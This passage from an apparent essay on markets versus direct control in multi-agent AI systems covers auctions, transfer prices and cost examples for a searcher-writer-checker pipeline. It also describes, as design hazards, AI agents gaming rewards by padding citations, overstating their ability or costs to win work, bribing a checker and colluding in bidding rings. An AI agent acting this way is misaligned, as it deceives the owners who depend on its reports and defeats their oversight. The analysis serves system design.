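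A market could also discover which agents to use and in what order. Qi and colleagues provide some support for this, since their population of agents found useful chains of specialists. In their financial test, though, replacing and revising agents mattered much more than auctions, and an owner can also replace and revise subroutines without a market.

The most ambitious claim for trading agents is that they could make "complete feedback" possible, meaning that a trainer could change any aspect of the system. In a market, anyone who sees an improvement could add a trader that profits if the change helps. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that this needs correctly designed incentives and still lacks a formal result. Such incentives are hard to design because the new trader profits from whatever raises the outside reward. For example, if the owner rewards citations, a trader that teaches writers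 to add unnecessary citations will profit.

The paper reports no experiments and lists several practical obstacles. Trying agents one after another is slower than gradient descent, and the market must store many more agents than it ends up using. The paper suggests training by gradients as usual and turning to a market only when changing the system's structure looks worthwhile.

### Why companies give orders

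In human economies, companies direct much of the work by instruction instead of trade. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because using a market is costly. When finding out prices and negotiating terms costs more than giving an instruction, a company does the job itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom added in 1994 that the weak incentives inside companies fit with the other terms of employment. An employee on fixed pay who uses the employer's tools and follows instructions has little reason to neglect whatever the employer can't measure, while an independent contractor has strong incentives and needs the freedom to act on them.

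Economists point to limits on coordination, information and incentives to explain why one giant company doesn't do everything by command. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that several of these limits arise because humans communicate slowly and mostly dislike work. Artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle give them rewards that don't favour shirking. Both points strengthen the case for running the parts of one system by command.

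But the same chapter compares a reward to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't specify everything in it and so can't be sure what the trained agent is pursuing. Software agents don't shirk out of a dislike of work, as people might, but their owner still has the measurement problem. A search agent, for example, will skip work if training happened to favour short searches.

Companies sometimes imitate markets by making one division pay another an amount called a transfer price. Suppose a search division spends 2 on each set of documents and charges the writing division 5. The documents are worth 8 to the writers on hard questions and 4 on easy ones. The writers won't buy them for easy questions, and the company loses 4 − 2 = 2 each time. At a price of 2, the writers buy for both kinds of question, as they should, but the search division makes no profit, so its accounts no longer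 show whether it performs well. Head office may also struggle to learn that the true cost is 2, because the search division gains by overstating it. With software agents, the owner can read the search agent's cost in the log and tell the writing agent when to call it.

Company divisions that compete for investment have a similar reason to exaggerate their prospects, and the company can't easily run two rival plans to see which is better. By contrast, the owner of an AI system can test two search agents on the same hundred old questions and doesn't have to rely on their promises.

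The argument from dispersed knowledge is also weaker when the traders are alike. Hadfield and Koh discuss AI agents that shop for people and misjudge what those people want. Prices stay informative if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. An internal market with three writers running on the same language model meets neither condition.

### Halfway designs

An owner can keep some features of a market and drop others.

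| Design | Failure it removes | Benefit it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fixes each agent's bid | Agents can't agree to bid low | Bids no longer reflect the particular question |
| Wealth counts in training but not in use | Agents can't earn, bribe or bankrupt rivals while serving users | Losses no longer weed out agents when the questions change |
| Code forces honest bids | Agents can't bid less than they think the work is worth | Profit as a sign of skill, or freedom from subsidies |
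| The centre estimates each agent's ability | Agents can't win jobs by boasting | Anything that only the agent knows about its chances |
| Trade takes place only between owners | Parts of one system have no balance to increase at their owner's expense | Prices no longer divide the credit inside each system |

Qi and colleagues combine fixed bids with wealth that counts only in training. If a newcomer has no rival when it first bids, their rule sets its bid just above zero. A lone buyer therefore pays its supplier almost nothing, even though it never chose to bid low. An owner who fixes bids this way still has to make sure that each step has rivals. Freezing wealth after training also leaves the habits that agents acquired during it, so a writer agent that got rich by padding will keep padding after the payments stop.

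Gemp and colleagues enforced honest bidding in their second-price auctions. Each agent has a small network that estimates the value of winning, and the program submits that estimate as the bid. Training rewards the network for accurate predictions rather than profit, so a false estimate gains it nothing. The same restriction would not make a language model honest, because the program can make the bid match the model's stated estimate but can't ensure that this is its actual estimate. When there was only one buyer, these auctions either needed subsidies or paid the sellers too little.

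A single owner could avoid both problems by forcing honest bids under the bucket brigade. A writer that values documents at 6.4 would then pay the searcher all 6.4, and the full value would travel back along the chain without subsidies or exact copies. But the writer would make no profit on average, so its balance would not reflect its skill and the owner could no longer select agents by wealth. The scheme would then be a method of estimating the value of each step, without traders. *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) uses markets similarly, to divide resources by calculating the competitive prices of an artificial economy.

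In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) describe an auction that assigns reasoning steps by calibrated competence, which is the agents' confidence after the centre has corrected it to match their real performance. They report that the auction improved on or stayed competitive with single models and routing methods on five main benchmarks. An owner who can correct the bids this way already has much of the information a router would need.

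Trade between owners is closest to what Miller and Drexler predicted, where each "firm" uses direct instruction internally and prices when dealing with others. The argument that private information justifies trade is also strongest here.

### The question-answering system with one owner

Suppose one library owns the searcher, the writer and the checker and has 1,000 questions to answer. Each action costs 1, so running all three parts on every question costs 3,000. The writer could answer 400 of the questions just as well without documents, so skipping those searches would save up to 400.

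A central controller could read each question and decide whether to search. At 0.05 per question, this costs 50. If the controller spots 300 of the 400 unnecessary searches, the library gains 250 after that cost. In a market, the writer could outbid the searcher whenever the writer knew the answer. Suppose the bids identify 360 of the 400, which is a generous assumption because models forecast their own success poorly. If three agents each consult the language model at three steps per question, also at 0.05 per call, bidding costs 450 and the library loses 90.

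Even if the library made bidding free, the market would be only 110 ahead of the controller. If a right answer is worth 10, an idle searcher would cancel that lead by spoiling eleven answers. The library does better to call the three parts as subroutines. It can then measure what the searcher contributes by rerunning a hundred old questions without documents, instead of inferring this from a price.

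A market would become attractive if the library had hundreds of overlapping specialists, no workable way to test them, and bids that carried real information about each question. *MarketBench* suggests that bids from off-the-shelf models don't yet carry that information.

### The same system with three owners

Now suppose the library owns only the checker, a software company owns the writer, and an archive owns the searcher. The library can't read the archive's logs, copy its searcher or order it to work. Half the questions cost the archive 1 because it can answer them from free pages, and the other half cost 5 because it has to use paid records, but only the archive knows which questions are which.

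The library could offer a flat fee of 3, the archive's average cost. But the archive would then earn 2 on every cheap question and lose 2 on every expensive one, so it would do best to return something useless whenever the search was expensive. Alternatively, the library could hold a second-price auction among several archives, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, up to a limit of 5. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), model providers likewise compete to sell their work to a single buyer. They bid beforehand, and the buyer settles payment only after an evaluation. If each archive's cost is 1 or 5 with equal chance, independently of the others, honest bidding leads to these prices:

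| Competing archives | Average price per search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.25 |

With two archives, the auction costs the library more than the flat fee would if the archive worked honestly for it. With four, the auction saves the library 0.75 per search, and the expensive searches get done. No central controller could match this by studying the questions, because the information about costs is held by companies that gain by hiding it.

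The four archives could form a ring in which three stay out of the auction and the fourth collects 5. If the ring operates in a share q of the auctions, the average price is 2.25 × (1 − q) + 5 × q, which reaches 3 when q is about 27 per cent. Below that share, the auction is cheaper than even an honest flat-fee archive, not counting the cost of running the auction. The library can't delete the members of a ring, and their profits are real money that they can take elsewhere. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent economy "permeable" when it connects to the human one in this way, and warns that such economies could pass on financial risks.

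The library should keep the checker as a subroutine with no balance of its own, so that neither supplier can pay it for a verdict. The software company can likewise control the parts of its writer through direct instructions. Before relying on competition between the archives, the library should also find out who supplied their bidding agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that a seller could build in collusion by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high, so archives that bought from the same seller might not compete with one another.
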